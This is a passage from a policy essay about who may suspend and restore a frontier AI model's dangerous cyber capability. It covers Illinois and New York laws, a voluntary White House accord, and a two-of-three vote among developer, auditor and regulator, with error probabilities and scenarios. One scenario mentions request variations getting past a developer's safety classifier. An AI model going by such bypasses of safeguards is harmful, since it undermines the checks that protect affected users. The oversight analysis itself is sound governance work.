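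The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules, including a safety framework that the developer writes for itself, but the audit provisions give the auditor no power to suspend or restore a model. The auditor will have to check restoration criteria only if the developer puts them in that framework. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the hospitals might not learn that it had loosened a rule until weeks later.

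Illinois's penalties are modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says only the state's attorney general can pursue them. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that developers will have to publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and report serious incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the law aims for more transparency so that the public can rely on developers taking due care. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier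 AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can also make rules. If the office's authority extends that far, a rule requiring developers to publish restoration criteria would be useful and impose little burden.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no single testing method.

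These commitments concern finding and fixing faults. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they do not cover who may suspend a model, who may restore it or how a customer could appeal. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The board committee could still help, because a company could require its approval before anyone loosens a major control.

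Anthropic also committed in September to embedded evaluators, outsiders working inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Such an evaluator could watch the company decide to restore a capability, months before an annual audit. The hospitals would gain much more if the company needed the evaluator's approval to restore it.

### A two-of-three rule

Suppose the developer, an outside auditor and a regulator agree that any one of them can suspend the cyber capability at once, but that restoring it takes two of their three votes. They publish their votes and reasons in a tamper-evident log.

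Assume that each of them misjudges the danger 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

which is much better than relying on any one of them. But a developer that loses money every day isn't a neutral judge. If it always votes to restore the service, the capability returns whenever either the auditor or the regulator agrees. The table compares the possibilities.

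| Rule for restoring the capability | Chance of restoring it while dangerous | Chance of keeping it suspended while safe |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three, all neutral | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Two of three, developer always votes to restore | 19% | 1% |
| Auditor and regulator must both approve | 1% | 19% |

**A false alarm.** On a Friday, a researcher reports that the model has written code to attack a common program, and the regulator suspends the capability. Over the weekend, the auditor finds that several weaker models already on public sale can write the same code. On Monday, the developer and the auditor vote to restore the service, although the regulator is still reviewing the report. The security firms lose access for three days, but without the vote they would have had to wait for the regulator to finish.

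The regulator could suspend the capability again on Monday afternoon, which would make the vote pointless. The rule therefore needs to bar a second suspension based on evidence the three have already considered.

This time the danger is real, because the researcher's method works against many kinds of software. The developer trains a classifier to block the original request and votes to restore the service. The auditor and the regulator find variations that still get through, and both refuse. The developer can't restore the capability alone, so the hospitals have some protection.

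However, the developer needs only one of the other two to make a mistake. There is a 19% chance of that, nearly twice the risk if the regulator decided alone. If the developer could call three votes in a row, and mistakes were independent from one vote to the next, its chance of winning at least one would rise to about 47%. A new vote should therefore require new evidence, just as a new suspension should.

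Requiring approval from both the auditor and the regulator, instead of a two-of-three vote, would cut the chance of a wrong restoration from 19% to 1% but raise the chance of a needless suspension from 1% to 19%. Given the benefits and losses in the worked example, the stricter rule is better when the chance that the capability is dangerous is above one third, which is also when suspending it becomes worthwhile. A two-of-three vote therefore suits a precautionary suspension based on thin evidence, and the stricter rule suits a suspension that tests have since confirmed was justified.

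All these figures assume independent mistakes. If the auditor and the regulator both relied on the developer's own test results, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second opinion would add little. Each needs its own access to the model.

If the regulator is captured because its senior officials hope to work for the developer, it may approve whatever the developer wants. The developer and the regulator then have two votes between them, and the auditor can't stop them. Under the stricter rule, the auditor could still refuse.

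A regulator can also fall under the influence of a rival company, or of a politician who has quarrelled with the developer, and refuse every request. The two-of-three rule works well in this case, because the developer and the auditor can restore a safe capability without the regulator. The stricter rule would give the regulator a permanent veto.

Whichever way the regulator leans, the best available result is that an honest auditor decides, so the choice of auditor matters more than the number of votes. If the developer chooses its own auditor, as in Illinois, it may be able to influence two of the three votes before any dispute begins. The three parties could instead draw the auditor by lot from an approved list and pay it a fixed fee from a common fund.

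The rule also needs legal backing to bind the regulator. A developer can bind itself by contract, or by encrypting the cyber module and giving away shares of the key, which gives the hospitals some reassurance. But a private agreement can't stop a government from using its ordinary powers to ban the model. The security firms would believe that a suspension will end only if a legislature required the regulator to lift it once the developer had met the criteria, and a court could enforce that duty within weeks.
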